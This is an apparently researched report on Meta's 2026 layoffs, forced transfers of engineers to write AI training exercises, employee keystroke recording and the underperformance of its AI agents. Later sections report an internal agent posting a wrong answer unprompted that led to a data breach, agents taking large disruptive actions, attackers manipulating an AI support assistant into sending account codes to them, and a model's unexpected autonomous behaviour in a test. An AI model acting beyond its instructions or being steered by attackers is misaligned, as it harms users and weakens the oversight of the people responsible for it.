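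This was deliberate, as Gale had announced two days earlier that Meta was eliminating managerial roles. It also helps explain the complaint Zuckerberg addressed in June that managers had too many people to oversee. If ten managers have ten reports each, and the company removes three managers but keeps all the reports, the remaining seven must oversee about 14 people each.

IBTimes UK infers from the low number of cuts in sales and marketing that Meta was protecting the functions closest to its revenue. That may be right, but the breakdown covers only two states, and Meta may employ much of its sales staff elsewhere.

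The losses also varied between teams. The overall cut was 10%, but Orosz reports that some teams shrank by 30% to 40% and struggled to keep up with their work, partly because Meta had transferred key engineers to AI work at around the same time. No team is known to have shrunk by the 60% in the most drastic scenarios.

### The lawsuit over how Meta chose people

Twenty-six of the employees who had received notice sued Meta in federal court in Oakland, California, on 13 July. They allege that the company used AI systems to help decide whom to lay off, and that people who had taken medical, parental or family leave were more likely to lose their jobs as a result (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*).

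According to the lawsuit, Meta relied on records of keystrokes and other activity, dashboards showing how much each person used AI tools, and performance rankings produced partly by algorithm. Employees cannot add to such scores while on leave, so someone away for four months of a six-month period would record about a third of the activity of an equally productive colleague who worked throughout. Ranking people on raw totals would put the first employee near the bottom even if no one intended to penalise leave. The plaintiffs say Meta made no allowance for time on leave.

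The American legal term for this effect is "disparate impact", which means that a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. The plaintiffs also allege, more directly, that one man's manager warned him he would be selected for the layoffs if he took medical leave.

Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made its decisions about the workforce. This does not fully answer the allegation, since a person can make the final decision while relying on a software-generated score. The plaintiffs still have to show that Meta used these scores to select people, and 26 cases among 8,000 are too few to establish a pattern without figures for everyone else. Because all 26 people had taken protected leave, their cases alone cannot establish whether people on leave fared worse than their colleagues.

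### Severance

Meta offered laid-off employees in the United States 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for every year of service, the same formula as in 2022. Someone with five years at the company would receive 26 weeks, or half a year's base pay. Base pay excludes stock awards, so for an engineer who received much of their income in Meta shares, that severance was worth much less than six months of normal earnings.

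Meta also agreed to pay for 18 months of health insurance for US employees and their families under COBRA, a federal law that lets people stay on a former employer's health plan, usually at their own expense. Gale told employees at an internal meeting in April that Meta had tripled this coverage. According to The American Bazaar, she said the company was trying to make a "shitty" situation "the best version possible". Meta also offered help with job searches and immigration status. Terms outside the United States were similar but varied by country.

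California law requires about two months' notice, which Meta appears to have given separately from the 16 weeks it offered. It notified people on 20 May and kept those in California and Washington on its payroll until 22 July, and those in New York until 20 August. IBTimes UK states that California law required about eight of the 16 weeks, which would make the offer less generous than it looked, but this is true only if Meta counted pay for the notice period towards the 16 weeks.

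Other technology companies offered comparable terms. The payments company Block, which had laid off about 40% of its staff in February, gave 20 weeks of salary plus one week per year of service, and six months of health coverage. Block gave more weeks of salary than Meta to people with under four years of service, the same 24 weeks at four years, and fewer after that.

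## Employees reassigned and recorded to train AI models

The 7,000 people Meta transferred in May kept their jobs, but many stopped building products and began writing exercises for AI models. Meta had also begun recording how its US employees used their computers so that its models could learn from the recordings. An engineer in the United States could therefore supply training data both by writing a coding problem for a model and through the clicks and keystrokes recorded while writing it.

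### The four AI units

SiliconANGLE names four units from Janelle Gale's memo of 18 May. Applied AI Engineering makes data and tests for Meta's models. The Agent Transformation Accelerator XFN (short for "cross-functional") was meant to bring AI agents into employees' daily work. Central Analytics tracks the productivity and performance of Meta's internal agents. SiliconANGLE gives no separate purpose for Enterprise Solutions. The name could refer to AI products for other companies or to software for Meta's own offices.

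In an April memo, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth had described the larger aim, which was for agents to "primarily do the work" while employees "direct, review and help them improve", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* connects his forecast with the Accelerator. Meta grouped the Accelerator and Applied AI Engineering under the name "AI for Work". Its head of product, Emily Dalton Smith, was leaving the company by mid-June, as Dunya News reported in *Meta head of product for 'AI for work' transformation is leaving company* (2026).

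Applied AI Engineering was about two months old when Gale wrote her memo. Its leader, Maher Saba, is a vice president who reports to Bosworth and had spent 12 years at Meta, partly in Reality Labs. Saba explained the unit's purpose in March by writing that good models need "real-world data, feedback, and evals" as well as researchers and computing power, according to *Meta May Cut Up to 20% of Staff as AI Investments Accelerate* (Jungco, 2026). "Evals", or evaluations, are tests of what a model can do.

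Meta moved at least 1,000 engineers into the unit in April, according to The Guardian. It had around 2,000 people by the day of the layoffs and about 6,500 in June.

The 6,500 members of Applied AI Engineering and the 7,000 transfers in Gale's memo overlap but are not the same group. If Gale did not count the 2,000 people already in the unit, roughly 4,500 of her 7,000 went there and 2,500 went elsewhere. The Guardian also reports that Meta sent some reassigned engineers to two teams whose work is more conventional than writing exercises for models. One builds cloud infrastructure for AI, and the other builds an internal agent codenamed Hatch.

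### How Meta chose people

Meta first asked for volunteers. It later told employees that "Transfers aren't optional", according to The Guardian. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an email in which Meta instructed managers to present the unit as a high priority that came "directly from Mark". Some employees called the process the "Draft", and Free Press Journal reports that they felt they had to either join or quit.

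Meta also told employees that they would be safe from the layoffs if they joined the unit. Someone who volunteered in early May may have liked the work, or may just have wanted to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing their job, so even the voluntary transfers are weak evidence that engineers found the unit attractive.

The forced reassignments broke with a long custom at Meta. Orosz (2026) argues in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* that the company's engineers had unusual freedom until around April. For years, Meta hired most engineers without assigning them to a team. They spent six weeks in a "bootcamp", tried small pieces of work with several teams, and picked one. They could also change teams easily later. Meta began to drop the bootcamp choice in about 2024, but engineers who had joined earlier remembered choosing their own work.

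It is unclear how Meta picked individuals. One engineer compared the process to *The Hunger Games*, a film in which the authorities choose young people by lot to fight, which suggests that the selection looked random from inside the company. But Orosz also heard that some teams had lost their best engineers, which would make sense if Meta wanted the best possible examples for its models.

Orosz estimates that 4,000 to 5,000 of the unit's members were software engineers, or 16% to 20% of the about 25,000 at Meta. In a later newsletter issue, *The Pulse*, he put the share at 20% to 30%. The lower estimate seems more reliable, because 30% would be 7,500 engineers, more people than the whole unit contained.

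Some teams lost far more than the average. Infrastructure engineers told Orosz that 30% to 50% of their colleagues had gone. He presents this as the rate for core teams generally, but it cannot have applied to all of Meta's 25,000 engineers, since half of them would be 12,500 people. Orosz names infrastructure and security as the worst affected.

### What a week's work involved

Free Press Journal describes the work as largely generating puzzles and coding problems. Orosz, who interviewed people in the unit, sets out the steps of the more demanding assignments:

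1. Think of a task that an AI model ought to be able to do.
2. Write tests that show whether a solution works.
3. Pack the task and its tests into a container, a self-contained bundle of software that runs the same way on any machine.
4. Read the code that the AI writes for the task, often drawing on feedback from several models, and give it feedback.

Suppose an engineer writes a small online shop whose checkout applies a discount code twice, and the task is to fix the checkout. One test checks that a $100 basket with a 10% code costs $90, where the faulty shop charges $81. Another checks that the same basket without a code still costs $100.

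A developer can then have a model attempt the repair 20 times. If five attempts pass the tests, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to write code like those five and less likely to write code like the other 15. This method is called reinforcement learning. A model learns very little from one broken shop, but training on many thousands of varied tasks can make it better at repairing code it has never seen.

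The method works only if the exercises are good. The engineer has to judge the difficulty well, because if all 20 attempts pass, or all 20 fail, the test results can't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Careless tests do more harm, because training can then reward wrong code. With only the first test in the example, a model could pass by charging $90 for every basket. Orosz concludes that the work does need capable software engineers.

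The feedback in the last step covers qualities that are hard to test automatically, such as whether code is easy to read. Engineers sometimes did a simpler version of this, generating a website and judging whether it looked good. Orosz says these assignments were less common, although they are closer to what most people mean by data labelling.

Developers can also use the same kind of exercise to test a model. Futurism's *The Grunt Work Will Continue Until Morale Improves* mentions puzzles for testing how reliable Meta's models were. Test exercises have to stay out of the training data, because a model that has already practised on them may score well from memory. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new ones.

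Employees who spoke to the magazine *Wired* called the work menial. The steps Orosz lists don't sound menial, but he also says the work becomes repetitive very quickly, which is consistent with the employees' description. Most of the engineers he spoke to found it hard to stay motivated day after day. Writing a good exercise always takes skill, but an engineer probably learns much less from the hundredth than from the first.

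### Zuckerberg's case for using employees

AI companies usually buy such material from contractors. At a company meeting on 30 April, Zuckerberg explained why Meta was using its own staff. The labour-focused outlet More Perfect Union published a recording on 19 May. He said the average intelligence of Meta's employees was "significantly higher" than that of people available through contractors, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI*. If employees built tools and solved tasks for the models, he expected Meta's coding ability to improve faster than that of competitors without "thousands and thousands of extremely strong engineers" (Common Dreams, 2026).

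He also told employees that it was not "strategically in your interest" for Meta to explain the effort in its usual detail. Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to keep their training methods from competitors, but this left the employees whose work and computers were involved with even less information than usual to judge the plan.

There is a good argument for the plan. Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, said in 2024 that a lack of data was the biggest obstacle to many new AI abilities, and that no stock of valuable data for agents was "just sitting around anywhere". He was then running Scale AI, which sold such data. The internet has plenty of text, but it mostly shows finished work and rarely includes a complete task with a working environment and a set of tests. Someone has to make these, and a better engineer will probably make better ones.

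Orosz reports that suppliers of training data pay software developers more than $100 an hour for this work, and repeats industry rumours that OpenAI and Anthropic spend more on such exercises than on training runs. At $100 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, 6,500 contractors would cost $1.3 billion. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 was about a hundred times as much, so the company could easily have afforded to hire them. Meta's reason for using employees must have been mostly quality, speed or secrecy.

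Zuckerberg's comparison of averages is weaker than it sounds, though, because Meta could have paid more and selected the best contractors, as its competitors presumably do at over $100 an hour. Quality also depends on motivation as well as skill. A contractor who chose the work may write better exercises than a brilliant engineer who resents it, and Meta had made the transfers compulsory.

Engineers assigned to write exercises also have to stop doing other work. Orosz reports that Instagram's trust and safety team lost around half its staff to data labelling and layoffs. On 30 May attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send verification codes to email addresses they controlled. Orosz blames code that AI had written and reviewed, along with the shortage of security staff. He relies on unnamed people inside Meta and infers part of his account from the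 timing, but a team that has lost half its members is more likely to miss such a flaw.

The transfer had some advantages for the engineers. They kept their salaries, avoided the layoffs and had time to look for another job. One engineer in the unit told Orosz that the work was motivating and interesting if they varied the technologies they used and set themselves challenges. The engineer expected more ordinary software work after the training phase. This is one person's account, but some of the harshest quotations about the unit also come from single sources.

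### Fifty people to a manager

Applied AI Engineering had few managers by design. In March, employees who knew the plan said that some groups could have as many as 50 individual contributors per manager, Jungco reports. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a ratio of around 50 to one.

A unit of 6,500 people needs about 130 first-level managers at 50 employees per manager, compared with 650 at ten per manager. The wider ratio also removes a layer of management. The 130 managers need only three people between them and Saba, while the 650 need 65 managers above them, who need about seven more. An engineer's complaint would pass through two people before reaching Saba instead of three.

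Gale's memo had also promised smaller teams, by which she may have meant the pods of three to five people that Meta was introducing elsewhere, not the full group of fifty. A manager with fifty people would then oversee between 10 and 17 pods. Meta also created the titles "AI pod lead" and "AI org lead", as The Next Web reported in *Meta is cutting 8,000 jobs to pay for AI* (2026). A pod lead could take over some of a manager's daily work.

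A pod lead may not be able to replace someone with authority who knows each person's work. This matters a great deal at Meta because of its performance reviews, in which Orosz describes managers fighting one another under quotas to get higher ratings for their own people. A manager who spends four hours preparing each person's case needs one working week for ten people and five weeks for 50. In practice, a manager with 50 people will prepare less and rely more on numbers such as how many tasks someone finished. Engineers then have a reason to finish many easy tasks, which lowers the quality of the training data.

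Employees also got the least attention from their managers when they needed it most. A settled team of experienced engineers might do well with an occasional conversation, but most members of Applied AI Engineering were only weeks into a job they had not chosen. Many would have wanted to ask how long it would last and how it would affect their careers.

The nature of the work partly offsets this, because each exercise is separate and has its own tests, so its author has to coordinate with far fewer people than someone who is changing Instagram. A manager can perhaps supervise 50 people who work independently, if the job is only to hand out tasks and check results. But one member of the unit complained to *Wired* of barely interacting with anyone, so this independence may also have made the job lonelier. Zuckerberg said in June that Meta planned to scale back such wide ratios of employees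 to managers.

### The recording program

The Model Capability Initiative, which employees call MCI, began in the week of 21 April. Fortune (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Meta announced it in an internal Meta Superintelligence Labs channel and began installing software on US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots.

The software ran only on a list of approved programs and websites. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reports that the list covered hundreds of websites, including Google, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, GitHub (where programmers store and share code) and the messaging service Slack. eWeek's *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs* adds Gmail, Google's chat service, Meta's internal assistant Metamate, and the program most Meta engineers use to write code.

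Meta wanted the recordings because its models were bad at simple computer tasks, such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using a keyboard shortcut. Without these skills, an agent is not much use even if it can write a good report. In the memo, Meta told employees that they could help the models "simply by doing their daily work", as Ars Technica reported in *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026).

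A recording becomes training data when the developer pairs what was on the screen with what the person did next. For example, an employee booking a meeting room sees a calendar and clicks on Thursday, then sees a menu, picks a room and presses Enter. A model can learn from many such sequences to predict the next action from the current screen, and an agent can then carry out that action. The screenshots are essential because a click's position, such as 400 pixels from the left edge, doesn't identify what the employee clicked on.

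A model can learn from the recordings how people usually operate a program, including their detours and mistakes. The engineers' exercises come with tests, so a model can also learn which of its own attempts succeeded. Meta planned to use both in Saba's unit. Four employees told The New York Times, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the unit would build AI tools from the recorded data.

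### Privacy and consent

Employees immediately asked Bosworth how Meta would avoid recording users' personal information, or their own medical and financial details. Platformer saw screenshots of the exchange. Bosworth said Gmail was on the approved list and suggested that anyone concerned avoid checking personal email on a work computer. Asked whether the project had gone through a privacy review, he said it had completed one of "the usual kind". He told another employee there was no way to opt out on a work laptop. Common Dreams reports that someone responded by calling his "callousness" towards his own staff concerning.

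The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* disputes Bosworth's assurance about the review. It says that employees had asked for the privacy reviews, including a "people data review" it describes as required for Meta's handling of employee data, and that nobody had provided a completed one. Both accounts could be true, since Meta may have completed a review without showing it to the petitioners. But a review that employees cannot read gives them little reassurance, especially when the executive in charge of the program is vouching for it.

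Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company would not use the recordings in performance reviews and had protections for sensitive content. Zuckerberg said on 30 April that "no human is looking at or watching" what people did on their computers and that the program had nothing to do with surveillance. The 26 former employees who sued in July allege that Meta used records of keystrokes and other activity to choose whom to lay off. They have not yet proved this, and they may be referring to monitoring software other than MCI.

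Meta did not record its European staff. Platformer attributes this to European privacy law and worker protections, and engineers told Orosz that British data protection rules had kept the software out of the United Kingdom. American employees had the same objections but much weaker legal rights.

Many also feared that they were training their own replacements. Meta had announced the layoffs within days of the recording program, and Bosworth's memo about agents doing most of the work made it easy to link the two. Recordings of people using menus could not by themselves reproduce an engineer's judgement about what to build. Combined with thousands of coding exercises by the same engineers, though, they might bring agents much closer to doing the routine parts of the job, which was Meta's stated purpose.

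### The petition and Meta's retreat

Employees taped fliers for the petition to office walls. Mack Ward, a software engineer, urged colleagues in an internal post to sign, arguing that it was "not too late to pump the brakes". More than 1,000 people had signed by 20 May and more than 1,600 by mid-June. DIGIT, a technology news site, later reported nearly 2,000 signatures.

The 1,600 people who signed the petition were only a little over 2% of the workforce that remained after the layoffs. They must have been a larger share of the employees Meta was recording, because the program covered only US staff. Some opponents may also have kept quiet in April and May, when Meta was deciding whom to dismiss. The petition doesn't show what most employees thought, but Meta changed the program three times in a month.

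Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta Superintelligence Labs, announced the first changes in early June. Employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and could ask for an exemption, though Kasriel did not explain who would qualify for one, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*. Avoiding the software for an eight-hour day would have taken 16 pauses, if Meta allowed that many. One employee had told the BBC that the situation was "very dystopian" (Quartz, 2026).

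Meta then suspended the whole program on 22 June after discovering that people throughout the company could see sensitive recorded data (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). A spokesperson told the BBC there was no sign that any employee had looked at the data improperly. Zuckerberg may therefore have been right in April that nobody was watching, but Meta had stored the recordings so badly that anyone at the company might have been able to. This makes the petitioners' doubts about the privacy review look much more reasonable.

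On 2 July, Bosworth told a staff meeting that if Meta restarted the program, it would record only people who had opted in. This reversed his April position. He also said that a review of the incident indicated that no employee data had been used to train AI, according to *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026), a Reuters article carried by Aaj News.

His statement may have referred only to the exposed data. If he meant all the recordings, Meta had monitored its US staff for two months, and lost a great deal of their trust, without yet training a model on the data. That would also be hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's statement on 30 April that Meta was using the program to "feed a very large amount of content into the AI model".

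### Protest and the executives' response

The most public outburst came in June, when someone interrupted a livestreamed presentation open to thousands of employees. The person complained about "being the company's bitch" and asked the presenters to tell a senior AI executive that he was "a piece of shit". One presenter covered their face. *Wired* heard a recording, so there is little doubt that it happened. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, calls it the loudest signal yet of how badly things had soured there, but one person's outburst doesn't show how many others felt the same.

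The best-known description of the unit comes from one anonymous employee, who told *Wired* "It's literally the gulag" and said that people there suddenly had no purpose in life. They were well-paid engineers who could resign, so the comparison with Soviet forced-labour camps is absurd if taken literally. The employee was complaining that the engineers had lost contact with colleagues and could no longer see what their work was for. Another employee called the work "soul-crushing" for most people and said almost everyone seemed unhappy.

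According to Futurism, *Wired* interviewed three employees for this account. Three people cannot represent a unit of 6,500, and unhappy employees are more likely than contented ones to contact a reporter. However, Orosz found his own sources, and they gave similar accounts. He also published figures from interviewing.io, a service that helps engineers practise for job interviews, showing that sign-ups from Meta jumped in May compared with a year earlier. Some of that increase must have come from people who expected to lose their jobs, so discontent with the AI work does not explain all of it.

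Remarks by Meta's own executives are better evidence, because they had reason to play down the problem. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, told an Instagram staff meeting that the past few months had been "difficult" and "brutal", and spoke of the "insanity of this company". He compared employees' situation to running a marathon in a hailstorm when "your teammate gets replaced and then we're recording you", and twice added "what the fuck". *Wired* also heard a recording of these remarks.

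Cox did not say who was to blame in the quoted remarks, though Orosz interprets them as an admission that the leaders above Cox had created the mess. Cox was praising Instagram's staff for launching features under these conditions, and he got a laugh. Still, he listed the transfers and the recordings together as things Meta had done to its employees, which Zuckerberg did not do in the published passages of the June memo.

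Bosworth's criticism carried more weight because Applied AI Engineering reported to him. He told employees that morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been", according to Boing Boing's *Meta lays off thousands, monitors workers, increases the snack budget* (2026). In an internal memo, he wrote that Meta had done an "atrocious job".

Stan and Orosz both present this as a verdict on the reorganisation. Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era* gives a narrower reading, in which Bosworth conceded that Meta had explained the AI shift badly but the company largely stood by the shift. He offered better communication and, according to Orosz, access to AI coaching tools, which fits the narrower reading better. Better communication would not have let engineers choose their teams again, and AI coaching was a poor substitute for a manager with time to talk.

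## How Meta's AI agents performed and what Zuckerberg said in July

### The assumption behind the smaller teams

For Meta to shrink its teams and have thousands of engineers write exercises, AI agents soon had to take over much of the work those people had been doing. Bosworth thought this was about to happen. In his April memo, he wrote that some tasks that had taken hours now took minutes, and that "soon we won't need to be in the loop on some tasks at all", according to Business Today (2026).

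The most drastic scenarios in Project OT required very large gains in output per person. A team that loses 60% of its members has to produce 2.5 times as much per person to keep its total output constant. If a pod of five replaces a team of 20, each person has to do the work of four.

Meta had some evidence that small teams could work quickly. *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (Tina, 2026) describes a 2025 pilot in which the product executive Ime Archibong set up five teams, each with two or three engineers and a designer. The teams used AI tools to build prototypes in four-week cycles, whereas Meta normally planned six months at a time. Archibong compared the method to fast breaks in basketball, which give a team more and better shots.

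The pilot was a reasonable test of how fast a small team can try out ideas. But a prototype has few or no users, so its makers don't have to keep it running overnight, protect anyone's data, or fit it into years of existing code. People who run Instagram or WhatsApp have to do all of this, and Archibong's teams could not show how much of that work an agent would take over.

### What Meta measured

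Reuters found four year-over-year figures in Meta's internal data. A made-up starting point makes them easier to compare.

| What Meta counted | Change in a year | Example: before | Example: after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal software platforms and infrastructure | +220% | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% | 100 | 136 |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | 10 | 14 |
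| Staff time spent resolving those incidents | +70% | 1,000 hours | 1,700 hours |

The first two come from a post Bosworth wrote in early June (Cornelißen, 2026, *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*). The incidents include service disruptions and possible data leaks. Meta declined to comment on any of the data, according to The Next Web.

The 220% figure covers software that Meta's own staff use, and the published accounts don't limit it to AI-written code. Engadget calls these systems "AI software platforms", but TechSpot and most other outlets describe them more broadly as internal platforms.

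Politis describes the 70% as the increase in the time staff spent resolving incidents, which is a total and not an average per incident. Because there were also 40% more incidents, the average incident took about 21% longer to resolve. If the time per incident had risen by 70%, the total would have grown to about 2.4 times its old level instead of 1.7 times. Tina gives the increase as "up to" 70%, so that figure may be the top of a range.

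If all four figures cover the same systems, incidents per code change fell by 56%, from 10 per thousand to 4.4. But this rate could fall without the code becoming any more reliable, because the size of a code change is arbitrary. An engineer who renames something in 40 files might submit one change, while an agent might submit 40. Users also care how often Instagram breaks, regardless of how much code Meta writes.

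Incidents per new feature are a better guide, and they barely rose, from 10 to 10.3 per 100 features. On this measure, Meta was shipping a third more features with roughly the same risk per feature, but repairs took longer.

All these ratios are rough because the figures probably don't cover the same systems. For example, a fault in Instagram's own code could raise the incident count without raising the count of internal code changes.

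The figures also don't show that agents caused the additional incidents. Meta moved infrastructure and security engineers to AI work in April and laid off a tenth of its staff in May, and either could have made failures more common and repairs slower. But The Next Web reports that infrastructure teams had flagged warning signs about reliability as early as March. The problems began before most of the transfers, so the large increase in new code is probably part of the cause.

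The 36% rise in features was substantial. Meta's headcount had grown by less than a tenth between autumn 2024 and March 2026, so features per employee must have risen by roughly a quarter. Even if AI caused the whole increase, Meta could have kept its output steady with about a fifth fewer people, which is not close to enough to justify a 60% cut.

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, had said in April that engineers' output was accelerating. Bosworth's data are compatible with her statement. Output had more than tripled if Li meant internal code changes, and had grown by about a third if she meant features that people could use.

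### Why more code is not more useful work

Writing code is only one step in making a feature, so a company could write code several times faster and finish only modestly more features. Suppose, as a made-up example, that engineers spend five working days writing the code for a feature and the team spends another 15 deciding what to build, designing it, reviewing the code, testing it and releasing it. If an agent writes the code five times as fast, the feature takes 16 days instead of 20, and the team can finish 25% more features in a year. If the agent writes the code instantly, the feature still takes 15 days, and the team can finish 33% more.

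The other steps can also become slower. Someone has to read each change before it goes live, so three times as many changes mean a longer queue for reviewers. Drawing on findings from DORA, a research program on software development, Harvey (2026) names code review in *AI is an Amplifier* as a bottleneck that companies must get past if they want lasting gains from AI. Harvey also argues that AI amplifies an organisation's existing traits, including its weaknesses. Meta made its own bottleneck worse by transferring engineers who knew particular systems well and would have been the best people to judge an agent's changes to them.

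Other companies have had the same problem. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, the company reviewed its quality controls and changed how it tests and monitors software and how much capacity it keeps for undoing faulty changes. Spotify treated the extra code as an engineering problem it could work on, which is some reason to think Meta's figures could improve too.

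Tina's conclusion that most of Meta's additional code was noise is stronger than the data support. Better internal tools may speed up work on features a year or two later, which a single-year comparison would miss. Some of the code was probably still wasted, because Meta had given its employees reasons to use AI whether or not it helped.

### The memo on AI-tool spending

Fortune (2026) reported in April that Janelle Gale had told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. In January, Meta changed its performance reviews so that the best performers could earn bonuses of 200% or more. An internal dashboard ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and AI companies charge by the token. Some employees left agents running for hours to climb the ranking.

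Employees on the dashboard used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user averaged 281 billion. Fortune priced these at $5 per million tokens, the rate for the cheapest version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. At that rate, the top user's tokens would have cost Meta about $1.4 million and the whole month's about $300 million. Meta may well have paid less, since large customers often negotiate discounts and employees may have used cheaper models for some of their work. The employee who ran the dashboard took it down, and Meta said it had not asked for this.

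That same month, Bosworth warned employees against using the tools for the sake of it and said that token use alone did not measure anyone's impact, according to The State of AI.

Meta then announced stricter controls in a memo to about 6,000 employees on 9 June. The Information (2026) revealed the memo three days later, the day Zuckerberg admitted mistakes in a memo of his own. According to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*, Meta warned of an "exponential increase" in AI use and expected its internal use alone to cost billions of dollars in 2026. Teams had been unable to see or control their spending. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) reports that Meta was building a platform to track use in real time, with spending limits and automatic alerts for sudden spikes. Meta planned to manage tokens through team budgets from 2027.

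"Billions" means at least $2 billion, or about $26,000 a year for each of the 78,000 people Meta employed in March. That could be excellent value for an engineer whose agent does half their work, but it is a waste for one whose agent runs only to raise a score. The memo is evidence that Meta could not yet tell these cases apart. It is weaker evidence about whether the tools work, because companies also limit spending on things that do. The State of AI notes that Uber and ServiceNow had used up their annual budgets for Anthropic's tools within the first few months of 2026.

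### Failures involving agents

In March an internal Meta agent meant to help engineers analyse technical questions posted an answer on a forum without being told to. The answer was wrong, and an engineer who followed it changed a configuration, giving employees access to data they were not authorised to see. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level, according to Gadget Review's *Meta's AI Agent Triggers Security Breach in Hours-Long Incident*.

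A Meta spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response". Clayton also said that proper checks would have avoided the incident. That is fair, since the engineer knew the answer came from a bot, but Bosworth's plan depended on people reviewing what agents produced, and here a person could have reviewed the answer and didn't. Careful review would have become harder as agents produced more work.

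In April an internal post warned that unchecked agents were carrying out "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute", The Next Web reports. An agent with broad permissions that misunderstands an instruction could, for instance, delete thousands of folders before anyone looked, whereas an engineer with the same misunderstanding might delete one and notice the mistake.

The best-known failure was the takeover of Instagram accounts on 30 May through Meta's AI support assistant. According to Tina, the attackers first got past a check that the request came from a normal region, then claimed that someone had stolen the account. The accounts included a dormant Obama White House page. Orosz counts this among a "string of embarrassing outages" that followed the cuts and transfers. This failure differed from the one in the April post because the assistant was a customer product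 and an outsider had manipulated it. In both cases, though, Meta had given an AI system more authority than it could handle reliably.

### The town hall of 2 July

At an all-staff meeting three weeks after his June memo, Zuckerberg told employees that the development of agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months. Meta's new structure had not yet brought the benefits the company hoped for. Zuckerberg also said that the reorganisation had not been as "clean" as it could have been, and that executives had misjudged the timing of the changes. Reuters heard a recording of the meeting.

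Zuckerberg said that when Meta began planning the restructuring in January and February, executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His "top people" told him they were worried that Meta would not "move fast enough to adapt". Meta's leaders therefore reorganised the company around what they thought agents would soon be able to do. When the agents fell short, teams had already lost the people whose work the agents were meant to take over.

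In July Zuckerberg named a wrong forecast and a decision that rested on it, whereas his June memo had conceded only unspecified mistakes. His explanation also changed. In the memo he presented the speed of AI as something outside Meta's control that made errors likely. In July he said agents had advanced more slowly than he had planned for. Both can be true, since a technology can change quickly and still disappoint someone who expected even more, but only the July explanation identifies an error by Meta's leaders.

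It resembles his November 2022 admission about the pandemic surge. Both times he had assumed a recent trend would continue and staffed the company accordingly. He hired too many people the first time. In 2026 he cut and moved people too early, though in the reported remarks he did not call the layoffs a mistake or apologise for them.

SiliconANGLE's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast* (2026) also reports that he told the town hall he had made mistakes and would "almost certainly make more". Those words come from the June memo, and Reuters does not report that he repeated them. Without them, the July remarks are more a specific diagnosis than a general apology.

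Four months before the town hall was early March, well before the layoffs. Zuckerberg was speaking in retrospect, so it would be unfair to conclude that he knew the agents had stalled when he went ahead with the layoffs in May. A slowdown is hard to recognise in its first few weeks, particularly when the number of code changes is rising fast.

His remark is poor evidence about AI agents in general. He said that progress had not sped up as expected, judging it against Meta's own plans, and progress could still have been steady. Much of Meta's trouble also came from code review, rewards for using tokens and the loss of experienced staff rather than from the models. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that Meta was "certainly not the only big tech company to have struggled with this". But Orosz reported in late summer that experiments at Anthropic and the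 software company Linear, in which agents fixed bugs automatically, were going better than anyone might recently have expected. People there still had to review the code before using it.

Zuckerberg expected Meta to see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months, or between early October 2026 and early January 2027. He did not specify which products or teams would deliver them, as The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta's AI agent progress is slower than expected* observed. This makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, because a popular new app would satisfy it even if agents did no more of the staff's work than before.

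### Muse and Meta's agents in late 2026

Meta did launch a popular new app. In January, Zuckerberg promised investors new AI products over the coming months and singled out agents that help people shop, but SiliconANGLE could not find any on Facebook or Instagram at the start of July. Meta released Muse, a personal agent for consumers, in late summer. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) dates the launch to August, while Reuters dates it to September.

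Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that Muse already had over 10 million account holders across the United States and Canada. "Our investments are paying off," he said in the accompanying results. That many accounts is a very fast start, but the total does not show how many people kept using the agent or what they trusted it to do.

Muse may have grown out of a planned consumer agent called Hatch, for which Meta considered charging up to $199.99 a month, according to a June report by The Information (2026). Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps. Muse will need that extra revenue because an agent uses far more computing power than a news feed. Zuckerberg plans to make Muse's use of computing ten times more efficient within a year and expects large profits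 within several years, according to *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

Meta's underlying models had also improved. Orosz judged Muse Spark, Meta's model before Muse Wonder, to be weaker than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic but stronger than Google's. In August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had shown unexpected autonomous behaviour during an internal cybersecurity test, much as other companies' models had, and said it was investigating.

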